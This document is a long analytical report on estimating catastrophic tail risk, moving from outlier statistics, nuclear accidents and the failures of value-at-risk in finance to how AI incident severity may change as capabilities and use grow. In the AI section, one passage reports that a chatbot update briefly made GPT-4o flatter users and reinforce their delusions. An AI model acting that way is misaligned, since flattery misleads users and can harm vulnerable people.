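One difficulty is masking, in which one outlier hides another. Suppose a record has 20 losses between $1 million and $30 million and two more of $2 billion and $2.2 billion. If an analyst tests for an outlier by comparing the largest loss with the second largest, the ratio is 1.1. A power law with α = 1 produces a ratio at least that large 91% of the time, so the test detects no outlier. The opposite error is swamping. If the analyst tests the three largest losses as a group, the two largest can make the $30 million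 loss look like an outlier too.

To avoid masking, the analyst can test the smallest suspected outlier first, with the larger ones removed, and then work outwards. Each test has to be stricter because there are several. In simulations by Wheatley and Sornette with 30 events and up to five suspected outliers, each test needed a false-alarm rate of about 3% to keep the overall rate at 10%.

The result also depends heavily on whether the fitted curve is right. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 events with no outliers, drawn from a distribution with a heavier tail than the one they fitted. Tests that should have had a 10% false alarm rate could have a rate of 30% to 50%. A standard check would have missed the error in the curve in about half of these samples.

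A bad fit can also hide an outlier. Jakarta looks too large for the distribution if the analyst fits only the ten or so largest Indonesian cities, but a line through the 35 largest is so shallow that Jakarta falls below it.

Tests for outliers around Black Monday, the stock market crash of October 1987, gave different results depending on how many large falls they included. Schluter and Trede tested the two largest daily falls in the Dow Jones between 1977 and 2005, after adjusting for changes in volatility, and found no outliers. Wheatley and Sornette object that the second-largest fall masked the largest. They tested the six largest together and found outliers, with a p-value of 0.04, meaning a power law would produce a result at least this extreme 4% of the time. But they chose to test six after seeing on a graph that six or seven points stood out, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

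### Nuclear accidents, 1946–2014

The most detailed application to a technology concerns nuclear power. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 events from English-language reports and news stories. Each event killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, and some were accidents at mines and fuel plants rather than reactors. The cost of each event includes damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and fines, plus $6 million per death. Because small events often go unreported, the analysis covers only those that cost more than $20 million.

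The annual number of these events per reactor fell from the 1970s on, dropping sharply after Chernobyl in 1986. It then stayed roughly constant at 0.002 to 0.003, or about one event a year across the world's 388 operating reactors. Someone who only counted events would have concluded that the industry had become safer and remained so.

The severity data are less reassuring.

| | Before 1980 | From 1980 |
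| --- | --- | --- |
| Events above $20 million | 44 | 59 |
| Median loss | $283 million | $77 million |
| Tail | Roughly exponential | Power law, α ≈ 0.55 |
| Costliest event | $8 billion (Rocky Flats, 1957) | $166 billion (Fukushima, 2011) |
| Events among the 15 costliest | 11 | 4 |

The median loss fell by a factor of more than 3.5, but the tail became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 suppressed moderate accidents while extreme ones became more frequent. Their list of the 15 costliest events, all above $1.3 billion, doesn't quite support this, because 11 of them happened before 1980, when there were fewer reactors. Catastrophes became rarer, though the worst became far more expensive.

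The change in the tail may also depend on the dataset. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, used an earlier version with 99 events and found an α of about 0.7, with no significant difference between periods.

Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage in the 2015 dataset. That share alone doesn't make it a dragon king, because a power law with an α as small as 0.55 can easily produce it. The largest event under such a power law typically accounts for around 45% of the total. Fukushima also cost about five times as much as Chernobyl, but an ordinary power law has a 40% chance of producing a gap at least that large.

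The 60% figure is also sensitive to cost estimates. A later list from the same researchers, published by the University of Sussex, puts the cost of Chernobyl at $259 billion instead of $32 billion. This makes Chernobyl the costliest accident and reduces Fukushima's share to less than 40%.

### The runaway regime

The better evidence for dragon kings comes from the radiation released in nuclear accidents. Wheatley and colleagues used a scale on which each additional point means ten times as much radiation. Most of the scores between 2 and 5 fit a power law. Above them is a gap, then a cluster of four accidents: Kyshtym in the Soviet Union (7.3), Fukushima (7.5), Three Mile Island (7.9) and Chernobyl (8.0). The next largest, Rocky Flats, scored 5.2, so even Kyshtym released more than 100 times as much radiation. Wheatley and colleagues interpret the cluster as a runaway regime, in which an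 accident past a certain point sets off further failures and operators lose control.

A model with a separate cluster of large releases fitted significantly better than a power law alone (p = 0.04). However, the fit used only the 15 largest releases, four of which are the supposed dragon kings. Wheatley and Sornette later ran several other tests on the same data. One identified the same four outliers, but two others found none. When they used the 20 largest releases, even the cluster model was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. They argue that the cluster model is the right test because the four points lie close together. It did detect clusters best in their simulations, but they knew about the cluster before they chose the test.

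Three Mile Island's place in the group is questionable too. In 2012, Sornette and colleagues left it out of their count of large releases because it released little radioactive gas and iodine. Without it, the cluster would have three events instead of four and would be weaker evidence.

In the cost data, the three apparent outliers are Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 sodium leak at the Monju reactor in Tsuruga, Japan. The p-value is about 0.1, so the evidence that they are true outliers is weak. Monju also doesn't fit the proposed mechanism, since the leak released no radiation and was expensive largely because the reactor hardly ever ran again. Wheatley and colleagues nevertheless built a second model with an even heavier tail, α = 0.4, for losses above $1.1 billion. They estimated that exponent from five accidents, with a standard error of 0.19, so it is statistically indistinguishable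 from 0.55.

We think the nuclear data make a runaway regime plausible for radiation releases but don't establish one for costs. A very heavy-tailed power law is enough to explain the costs.

### Safety analysis and the accident record

Sornette and colleagues also compared the record with safety analyses based on event trees. The analyses estimated the chance of core damage at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large early release of radiation at about ten times lower. By 2012 the world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 years in total.

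| | Expected, using the most pessimistic figures | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core damage | 1–1.5 | 3–5 |
| Large releases | 0.1–0.15 | 2–4 |

The observed numbers are ranges because Fukushima's three damaged reactors can count as one event or three. If they count as one, the core-damage result could be bad luck, since the chance of three or more events is 8% to 19% when 1 to 1.5 are expected. Bad luck is a much weaker explanation for the releases, since the chance of two or more is about 1% or less.

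Sornette and colleagues compared the costs in their dataset with a curve from a 1970s US safety study, which they say later studies broadly confirmed. Events above $1 billion were about 100 times more frequent in the dataset than on the curve.

Safety analysts reply that critics ignore the limited scope of these studies. Many cover only normal operation, or only accidents that begin inside the plant, so they leave out events like the tsunami that struck Fukushima. The analysts consider the method sound and want more comprehensive studies. This is a fair defence of using event trees to find weak points in a plant, but it also means nobody should quote the resulting number as the total risk.

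The comparison is also unfair because eight of the 15 costliest events in the 2015 dataset happened at weapons plants, at Britain's Sellafield complex or at an experimental reactor in Idaho, which these studies did not cover. Sornette and colleagues say that their database isn't reliable enough for policy recommendations. The factor of 100 is therefore a rough indication of the gap for power stations.

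They also offer a simple model of how such a gap could arise. An accident grows in stages. At each stage it continues with probability β, and each new stage does Λ times as much damage as the one before. If Λ is greater than 1, the losses have a power-law tail with

α = |ln β| / ln Λ

The safety studies correspond to β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, which gives an α of about 2.2. The record corresponds to β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which gives an α of about 0.5. Errors of five percentage points in β, the chance of continuing, and 5% in Λ, the growth factor, are enough to turn a risk with a finite average into one with an infinite average. This model has no dragon kings, because β and Λ are the same at every stage, so safety analysis can badly understate the risk of catastrophe even without them.

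### A forecast for 2015 to 2025

Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island (about $2.8 billion in 2013 dollars) within ten years, a forecast we can now check.

No reactor accident in the ten years to April 2025 seems to have cost that much. This is less clear under the dataset's broad definition, which counts lost output. In 2022 the French utility EDF had about a dozen reactors shut down because of cracks or suspected cracks in their pipes, and the lost output cost it many billions of euros. A researcher compiling the dataset might include this, though most people would call it a maintenance problem.

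Suppose we leave it out and say the accident didn't happen. The forecast gave that outcome a 50% chance. If the true rate were only a tenth as high, the chance would have been 93%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2015 should now give the forecast's rate a probability of 35%, a modest change. An accident would have been much stronger evidence, favouring the higher rate by about seven to one. To reject the forecast's rate with 95% confidence, we would need about 43 years without such an accident.

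The forecast provides even less evidence about dragon kings. With the same event rate, the plain power law gives a 54% chance of an accident this costly, slightly more than the dragon-king model does. The two models differ mainly for much larger losses. An accident as costly as Fukushima has a return period of about 75 years in the dragon-king model and about 120 years in the plain one, and it would take centuries of observation to tell which is right. The researchers' estimate has since changed by more than this difference. In a follow-up with 216 events, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette put the time needed for a 50% chance of such an accident at 60 to 150 years, compared with 50 in the 2015 paper.

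### The case for doubt

Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, developed a simple test for dragon kings and found fewer than Sornette had. They fitted a power law to the largest 10% of events, leaving out the top 1%, and drew a band around it to show how much random variation to expect. Points outside the band are candidate dragon kings.

They first tried it on US insurance losses from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. The three largest were Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of 11 September 2001. All three lay inside the band, although two had looked like outliers when researchers fitted a curve to all the losses.

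The Nasdaq drawdowns gave a similar result. When a stretched exponential, the type of curve Sornette had used, was fitted only to the tail, even the worst crashes weren't outliers, but when it was fitted to all 1,543 drawdowns, nearly all of the largest 10% were outliers. Janczura and Weron conclude that the curve was wrong and that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature".

Sornette and Ouillon reply that the break between the smallest 90% and the largest 10% of drawdowns is the discovery, since it shows a second mechanism. They may well be right, but then about 150 drawdowns in 29 years would be dragon kings, and the term would no longer mean something exceptional. The break is also weak evidence of a second mechanism, because many ordinary distributions don't follow a stretched exponential over their whole range.

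The test finds some outliers in electricity prices. In Australia, prices at nearly all daytime hours had extreme jumps significantly beyond the fitted power law. In Germany, only some night-time prices did. The paper treats outliers to power laws as real, but calls the claim that such events are predictable "controversial".

The way researchers select data can also make an event look like a dragon king. Sachs and colleagues found that smaller earthquakes around Parkfield, California, implied a maximum magnitude of about 5.65, but a 2004 earthquake there reached 5.95. However, they had drawn the boundary of the area around that earthquake's aftershocks, and the earthquake released only about twice the predicted energy. They also added two exceptional floods, one more than 1,000 years old, to a 42-year record of Colorado River floods, and the largest flood in a millennium will look like an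 outlier in any record that short.

Many systems show no sign of dragon kings. Sornette and Ouillon report that landslides and wildfires follow power laws up to the largest events, and that the largest volcanic eruptions are, if anything, rarer than a power law predicts. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) calls the evidence inconclusive in several cases, including earthquakes.

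### What a perfect fit would miss

Even if dragon kings are rare, they matter for extrapolation because small events show no sign of them. Suppose that ten events a year cost at least $1 million, and that each has a 10% chance of growing tenfold, then a 10% chance of growing tenfold again, and so on. This gives a power law with α = 1. Now suppose that once a loss reaches $100 million, the chance of growing tenfold rises to 50% because the failure becomes self-reinforcing.

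| Loss of at least | Same mechanism throughout | Runaway above $100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | Once a year | Once a year |
| $100 million | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| $1 billion | Once in 100 years | Once in 20 years |
| $10 billion | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 40 years |
| $100 billion | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 80 years |

An analyst who knew every loss up to $100 million exactly would get the same curve in both cases. In the second case, that curve would understate the rate of $1 billion losses by a factor of 5 and the rate of $10 billion losses by a factor of 25. Recording more small events would make the estimate of α more precise but wouldn't correct this error, because the runaway would appear in the record only through the catastrophes it caused.

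An analyst who can't rule out a runaway can include it as one scenario among several, as Wheatley and Sornette recommend. As with the choice between a lognormal and a power law, even a small weight on the worse scenario matters a lot. Giving the runaway a 10% weight raises the expected rate of $10 billion losses from one in 1,000 years to one in about 290. The analyst can't estimate this weight from the small events, so it has to be based on knowledge of the system, such as whether failures can spread or whether operators can still intervene once a loss is large. For AI, one reason to give the runaway some weight would be a capability threshold beyond which failures become much harder to contain.

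But assuming a special class of large events can also make an estimate too low. Some seismologists believed that each section of a fault tends to produce earthquakes of a characteristic maximum size. Hazard maps for north-eastern Japan relied on this idea and treated a magnitude 9 earthquake there as practically impossible until one caused the Fukushima disaster in March 2011.

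## Financial risk models calibrated on calm periods

Banks and investment funds record a profit or loss every trading day, so they have far more data than researchers who study reactor accidents or wars. Some of their risk models still failed badly, because the firms had fitted them to data from calm years and markets then changed. In this section, "catastrophe" means a loss large enough to bankrupt a big financial firm.

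### How a calm year produces a low number

A bank with a one-day 99% value at risk of $10 million should expect to lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or about 2.5 days a year.

The simplest way to calculate value at risk is to take the bank's current holdings, work out what they would have gained or lost on each of the last 250 trading days (about a year), and sort the results. The 99% value at risk lies between the second-largest and third-largest losses. *Value at Risk*, an introductory text, compares the window of past returns to a roulette wheel that the economy spins every day. The method works if tomorrow's return comes from the same distribution as last year's returns.

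Many analysts instead summarise the window by its volatility, the standard deviation of daily returns, and assume that returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Then

99% value at risk = 2.33 × daily volatility × value of the portfolio

For a $1 billion portfolio with a daily volatility of 1%, this gives $23 million. If volatility rises to 4% in a crisis, the right figure is $93 million, but a bank whose window contains only calm days will still report $23 million just before the crisis.

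The error is much worse for larger losses. With a volatility of 1%, a 7% fall in one day is a seven-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about 1 in a trillion. With a volatility of 4%, the probability is 1 in 25.

Suppose 1% of trading days belong to crises. A 7% fall then happens about once in 2,500 days, or ten years, and almost always during a crisis. To estimate that rate, an analyst has to know how often crises occur and how volatile markets are during them, and data from a calm year contain almost no information about either.

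The reported value at risk also rises slowly once a crisis begins. After ten days at 4% volatility, the window still holds 240 days at 1%, and the combined volatility is √((240 × 1² + 10 × 4²)/250), or about 1.26%. The reported value at risk has risen only from $23 million to $29 million. When the crisis ends, the bad days stay in the window for a year, so the reported risk is too high during that time.

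### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. According to Rahl in *Value-at-Risk*, it returned nearly 30% a year from 1994 to 1997, and its returns varied less than those of the US stock market. The fund told investors that the standard deviation of its daily results was $45 million. It had about $4.8 billion of its own capital at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*.

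If daily results were independent and normal, with an average of zero, the standard deviation over a year would be $45 million × √250, or $711 million. Losing the whole $4.8 billion in a year would be a 6.7-standard-deviation event, which should happen less than once in 100 billion years.

The fund came close to doing so within months. Russia's economy collapsed in August 1998, and investors everywhere sold risky assets of the kind LTCM held. *When Genius Failed*, Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, puts its loss on 21 August alone at $553 million, or 12 times the standard deviation the fund had stated. The chairman of a U.S. House committee said at a hearing that it had taken the New York Fed and a consortium of 14 banks to keep the fund solvent.

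Taleb writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that he heard two of the partners call the loss a "10 sigma" (ten standard deviation) event, as if this excused them. Such an event has a probability of about 1 in 10²³ under a normal distribution, but about 1 in 5,000 under a heavy-tailed distribution with α = 3, a common estimate for daily share prices. Taleb argues that we learn more about the model than about the loss when the model gives such an absurd result. Someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal distribution should therefore have abandoned it after one such day.

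*Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) concludes that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on short-term history and concentrated its bets. Borrowing made both more dangerous. A fund that borrows $24 for every $1 of its own loses all its own money if its assets fall by 4%. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) treats excessive borrowing as the main policy issue.

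### Goldman Sachs, August 2007

By mid-August 2007, Goldman Sachs's hedge fund GEO was down 27% for the year. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Some commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated the real figure for a normal distribution:

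| Size of daily loss, in standard deviations | Expected once in every |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 years |
| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3 billion years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

One such day is about as likely as winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. Dowd and colleagues suggest, somewhat sarcastically, that investors must choose between incredibly unlucky managers and incompetent ones.

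Under the same heavy-tailed curve with α = 3, a 25-standard-deviation day should happen about once in 300 years. They are therefore too quick to dismiss heavy tails as a defence on the grounds that a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times larger would still be negligible. Several such days in a row would still be practically impossible if the days were independent. More likely, the fund's estimate of standard deviation was out of date. If volatility had risen tenfold, the moves Viniar described were only 2.5 standard deviations by the new measure, and a run of them would be much less surprising.

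### Mortgage securities

Before 2007, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold securities backed by the payments. Holders of the safest securities lost money only after defaults had made the riskier ones worthless. Rating agencies estimated the chance of losses largely from data on years of rising house prices, when a borrower in trouble could usually sell the house or refinance.

An and colleagues tested this kind of model in 2012. They fitted it to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) from 2003, then used it to predict defaults on loans from 2006. The model predicted roughly 40% fewer defaults than occurred.

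The ratings were wrong by far more. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* that Standard & Poor's estimated that AAA-rated collateralised debt obligations, which repackaged such securities, had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

A default rate that is wrong by less than a factor of two can produce an error this large because mortgages tend to default together. Suppose a security loses money only if more than 15 of 100 mortgages default. If each mortgage independently has a 5% chance of defaulting, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose the default rate is 3% in a good housing market and 23% in a bad one, and one market in ten is bad. The average default rate is still 5%, but the chance of a loss is about 1 in 10. An analyst with data only from good markets would not see the 23% default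 rate or the tendency of mortgages to default together.

### Four separate mistakes

These failures had several causes, and correcting one would not have corrected the others. The 7% fall is a convenient test for the first two, the thin-tailed curve and the calm window:

| Probability of a 7% fall in one day | Calm window (1% volatility) | Crisis volatility (4%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal distribution | 1 in 780 billion | 1 in 25 |
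| Heavy tail, α = 3 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 36 |

A heavier tail raises the expected frequency of a loss of this size from never to about once every seven years, but during a crisis that is still too low by a factor of nearly 50. With the right volatility, the shape of the tail hardly matters for this loss, though it would matter for a 20% fall.

Regulators were partly responsible for the short windows. According to Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, they required banks to use at least 250 days of data, and most supervisors did not allow more. Yet average daily volatility could move between 0.5% and almost 2% within a few years. Regulators also wanted the value at risk over ten days, at the 99% level. A year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, too few to show what happens in one period out of 100. Daníelsson estimates that calculating the ten-day value at risk directly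 would take at least 3,000 days of data, or 12 years.

Daníelsson also tested common models on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, with about 2,500 daily forecasts for each during the 1990s. For one widely used type of model, losses exceeded the 99% value at risk between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as they should have. Every method overestimated the risk of bonds and underestimated the risk of Microsoft shares. Using shorter windows of past data did not make the forecasts more accurate. He tested each asset separately, which he calls the best case for the models because it avoids the problem of correlation.

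A portfolio's risk depends heavily on the correlations between its assets. Daníelsson cites a study by Erb and colleagues in which the correlation between US and German returns was 8.6% in months when both markets rose and 52% in months when both fell. Sorting months this way distorts correlations, but it would distort both figures equally if returns were symmetrical. In a portfolio split evenly among 100 equally volatile assets, raising every correlation from 8.6% to 52% would multiply the portfolio's volatility by 2.3, even if no single asset became more volatile.

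The fourth mistake is the hardest to correct, because people change their behaviour in response to the model. Daníelsson contrasts risk managers with meteorologists, whose forecasts don't affect the weather. By 1998, most financial institutions used similar models, and many had risk limits based on value at risk. When a measure of volatility jumped from 16 to 40 for some assets, many firms breached their limits at the same time and sold the same assets, which made prices fall further. He describes a similar pattern in the 1987 crash, when "portfolio insurance" strategies required many investors to sell futures at once. He concludes that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes".

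Mortgage lenders' incentives changed before the crisis. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to check whether the borrower's job is secure, but one that plans to sell it has more reason to care about the numbers investors will see, such as the credit score. In *Statistical default models and incentives*, they criticise default models for relying on these numbers without accounting for the change in lenders' incentives.

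Suppose borrowers with a certain credit score default 5% of the time if they have secure jobs and 15% if they don't. While lenders turn away the second group, the recorded default rate for that score is 5%, which is correct. If lenders stop checking job security and half of the new borrowers have insecure jobs, the rate doubles to 10% with no change in the scores. More data from the earlier years would only make an analyst more confident in the 5% figure, which no longer applies.

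Changed incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because default models have also failed in periods when private securitisation hardly existed. Some economists mostly blame house prices. They argue that once prices fell, borrowers defaulted about as often as existing research implied, and that analysts' real mistake was failing to foresee such a large fall. Both accounts may be right, but they call for different remedies. Analysts could have allowed for the fall in prices by including it as a scenario, but to allow for changed incentives they would have needed information about how lenders were choosing borrowers.

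### What value at risk is good for

Value at risk was meant for ordinary days, though critics sometimes blame it for failing to capture extreme losses. A bank should expect losses above its one-day 99% value at risk two or three times a year, so these losses provide little evidence about its risk of bankruptcy. *Blame the models* (Daníelsson, 2008) says that such models are useful for measuring frequent small events, but not for events that threaten the whole system.

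Banks still need a common measure of risk to set limits for both a bond trader and an oil trader. Jan-Peter Onstwedder, a risk manager quoted in VoxEU's *Appropriate use risk models part I*, accepted that models based on the past have shortcomings. But he wrote that "it is very easy to criticise from the sidelines" and asked for a practical and objective alternative.

Some models also cope better than a plain window, by giving recent days more weight. In one common version, each day counts for 6% less than the day after it. In the earlier example, with ten days of crisis after a long calm, the typical results would be:

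| Method | Estimated volatility | 99% value at risk for $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 days, equal weights | 1.26% | $29 million |
| More weight on recent days | 2.8% | $65 million |
| True crisis value | 4% | $93 million |

In Daníelsson's tests, normal-distribution models with changing volatility generally did best at the 95% level, where a loss exceeds the estimate one day in 20. For losses that happen one day in 1,000, methods based on extreme-value theory did best.

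But no weighting of past data helps on the day before a crisis, when all the data come from a calm period. Jorion cites research that found little evidence that anyone can predict volatility more than ten days ahead. Models that adjust faster to new data can also overreact. During the Asian crisis of 1997, one model's value at risk for the Hong Kong stock market reached 19% and took more than a month to settle, mainly because an 18% rise after the crash increased the model's estimate of risk.

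### Stressed windows, expected shortfall and stress tests

After 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, required banks to calculate a second value at risk using data from a year of severe stress. For the example portfolio, a stress window with 4% volatility gives a value at risk of $93 million, no matter how calm last year was. This corrects the calm-window problem if the next crisis resembles the one in the chosen year.

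Another reform replaces value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond a cut-off. Daníelsson points out that a bank with a value at risk of $1 million could have a maximum loss of $1.1 million or $100 million, and expected shortfall would be different in the two cases. The new standard uses the average of the worst 2.5% of days. For a normal distribution, that average is 2.34 times the volatility, almost the same as the 2.33 for a 99% value at risk. For a heavy tail with α = 3, it is about 11% higher than the 99% value at risk.

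The choice of calibration window matters more than the choice between value-at-risk and expected shortfall, because a calm year gives a low figure for both. Expected shortfall also needs much more data to check than value-at-risk does. Macrosynergy's *The risks in statistical risk measures* summarises a paper by Danielsson and Zhou that found that estimates of either measure would need half a century of daily data to behave as theory predicts.

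A stress test doesn't require an estimate of how likely a crisis is. The regulator describes a scenario, such as a deep recession with a fall in house prices. Analysts estimate how much each bank would lose on its loans and investments and how much it would earn, then check whether it would have enough capital left. The scenario can be worse than any crisis in the data, but the test covers only crises the regulator has thought of.

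Two recent episodes provide some evidence on how well these reforms work. On 16 March 2020, US shares fell by 12%, the largest one-day fall since 1987. So many banks had losses larger than their value at risk that European and British regulators softened the rules that would have raised their capital requirements. No very large bank failed, but this is only weak evidence for the reforms because governments and central banks supported borrowers and markets on an enormous scale.

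In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. The market-risk rules apply mainly to assets that banks trade, but the bank held these bonds as long-term investments. A stressed window from 2008 would not have helped much, because interest rates fell that year and US government bonds gained value. The Federal Reserve had not yet included the bank in its stress tests, and the 2022 test would probably have missed the danger because its main scenario assumed low interest rates.

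The reforms are still incomplete. In March 2026, US regulators proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall in the rules for trading losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). The law firm Debevoise (2026) reported that the regulators expect the whole package, together with the changes to stress tests, to lower capital requirements modestly. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the month.

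Britain will apply most of its new rules from January 2027 but will delay those on banks' own market-risk models until 2028, according to HM Treasury. The EU's market-risk rules also start in January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes three years of relief for banks whose requirements would rise, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of banks' own models.

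In September 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to invite comments on its stress-test scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outside experts who comment may find errors in the models. But the more banks know about a test, the more easily they can choose assets that do well in it, as lenders did with credit scores.

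### Beyond finance

Calibrating a model on a calm period can mislead in any field where conditions change, even if the model predicts small events well. A bank can find out within a few years whether its losses exceed its 99% value at risk about as often as they should, but it can't check an estimate of a once-in-a-century loss in the same way.

Changes in behaviour could also make models of AI risk less reliable. If an insurer covering AI risks set premiums by a checklist of safeguards, companies would have a reason to adopt those safeguards and neglect others, and past losses among companies with good scores would become a poor guide to future ones. In financial markets, a fall in prices can directly cause more selling, but a chatbot's error doesn't usually cause errors in other chatbots. AI incidents may also lead developers to fix faults, making the next incident less likely.

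The statistical remedies are harder to transfer to AI. Banks measure their results daily in money and can choose a stressed period from several past crises, but AI has neither daily loss data nor a past crisis to calibrate on. Stress tests are more promising because they can use scenarios that have never happened. But a bank knows what it owns and roughly how much each asset would lose in a recession, while an AI company would have to guess at many of the steps between a model's failure and the final loss.

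Operational risk is the closest banking equivalent to AI incidents, since it includes system failures. The largest US banks have estimated it with their own models. The March 2026 proposal would abolish that approach and base the capital requirement mainly on the volume of a bank's business. Even with very little loss data, a regulator could similarly tie the insurance required for an AI model to how widely companies use it, but this would not estimate the chance of catastrophe.

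## How AI failures change as capabilities grow

Banks had trouble with models calibrated on calm years. AI has never had a calm period, because the systems, their tasks and their users all change within months. The rate and severity of AI incidents are therefore probably non-stationary, for several reasons that need different corrections. In this section, "catastrophe" means a loss of $100 million or more, the low end of the insurers' range.

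### Six sources of change

| Source of change | What it affects | Likely effect on catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More use | Number of incidents | More |
| New models every few months | Kinds of failure | More or fewer |
| New abilities and permissions | Size of the largest losses | More |
| Attackers who adapt | Number and kinds of attack | More |
| Better safeguards | Number and size of losses | Fewer |
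| Many users of a few models | How many losses occur at once | More |

Increased use is the easiest factor to correct for, if someone measures it. An analyst can divide the number of incidents by the amount of use, as road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. The other five factors change how much harm a given amount of use does.

After a developer replaces a model, much of the incident record describes a system that few people still use. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because the model had started to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Data on the earlier version would have been a poor guide to how the model behaved that week. But Trout and colleagues argue that rapid replacement also has an advantage. Because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, losses from a hidden fault have less time to accumulate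 than losses from a toxic chemical.

Severity can change even if the model stays the same. A chatbot that invents a refund policy may cost an airline one refund, but a company could lose far more if it lets the same model, with the same error rate, approve payments.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that when insured firms depend on a few models, all the firms using a failed model can claim at once. This concentrates losses in fewer years. Suppose 1,000 firms each use a model that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a failure would cost each firm using it $200,000. If each firm has its own model and the failures are independent, an insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $2 million. If they all share one model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $200 million in the other. The average cost is the same, but moving from separate models to a shared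 one would make most years look safer while creating a 1% annual chance of catastrophe.

This example is too pessimistic about current AI in one respect. Trout and colleagues note that each large provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider.

### Doubling severities with a flat count

Suppose 100 incidents happen every year and their severities follow a power law with α = 1. The smallest loss is $10,000 in the first year, and the whole distribution doubles in scale each year. The chance that an incident costs at least $100 million is the smallest loss divided by $100 million, so it also doubles each year.

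| Year | Incidents | Smallest loss | Expected catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | $10,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | $20,000 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 100 | $40,000 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 100 | $80,000 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 100 | $160,000 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 100 | $5.1 million | 5.1 |

The average over the first five years is 0.062 catastrophes a year, or one every 16 years. The rate in year 5 is 2.6 times that average, and the rate in year 10 is about 83 times that average.

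The count can't serve as a warning, and the record has a 73% chance of containing no catastrophe. A test of the tail's shape wouldn't help either, because the pooled losses above $160,000 still follow a power law with α = 1.

Anyone who records losses in money would easily see the trend in the ordinary losses, though, because the median rises from $20,000 to $320,000 in four years. An analyst can then scale up the older losses to match the latest year, much as insurers adjust old claims for inflation. This corrects the estimate for year 5, but the estimate for year 10 also depends on whether the doubling continues. It can't continue for long, since even the smallest incident would cost $5 million by year 10.

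The analyst could also discard the older data, but that leaves only 100 losses. The margin of error on α could then move the estimate by a factor of 3.6 in either direction, which is worse than the error the analyst was trying to remove.

The error is larger when the tail is lighter (higher α), because doubling the scale multiplies the rate of catastrophes by 2^α. The 83-fold error for year 10 would be about 24-fold with α = 0.7 and 590-fold with α = 1.5.

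### Incidents and use from 2023 to 2025

The most detailed attempt to measure these trends is a July 2026 study by Trout and colleagues, who wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They built one index of incidents and another of AI use, each an average of several data series and scaled to start at 1.

The incident index combines news-based entries from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on moderation, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice, to balance the consumer figures.

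| | 2025 value (2023 = 1) | Range when one series is left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | 3.77 | 2.54–5.94 |
| Use | 19.26 | 15.13–33.58 |
| Incidents per use | 0.20 | 0.11–0.31 |

Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents per use fell by about 80% in two years. The researchers repeated the calculation, leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. In that version, the incident index rose to 146 because the companies had published hardly any figures for 2023.

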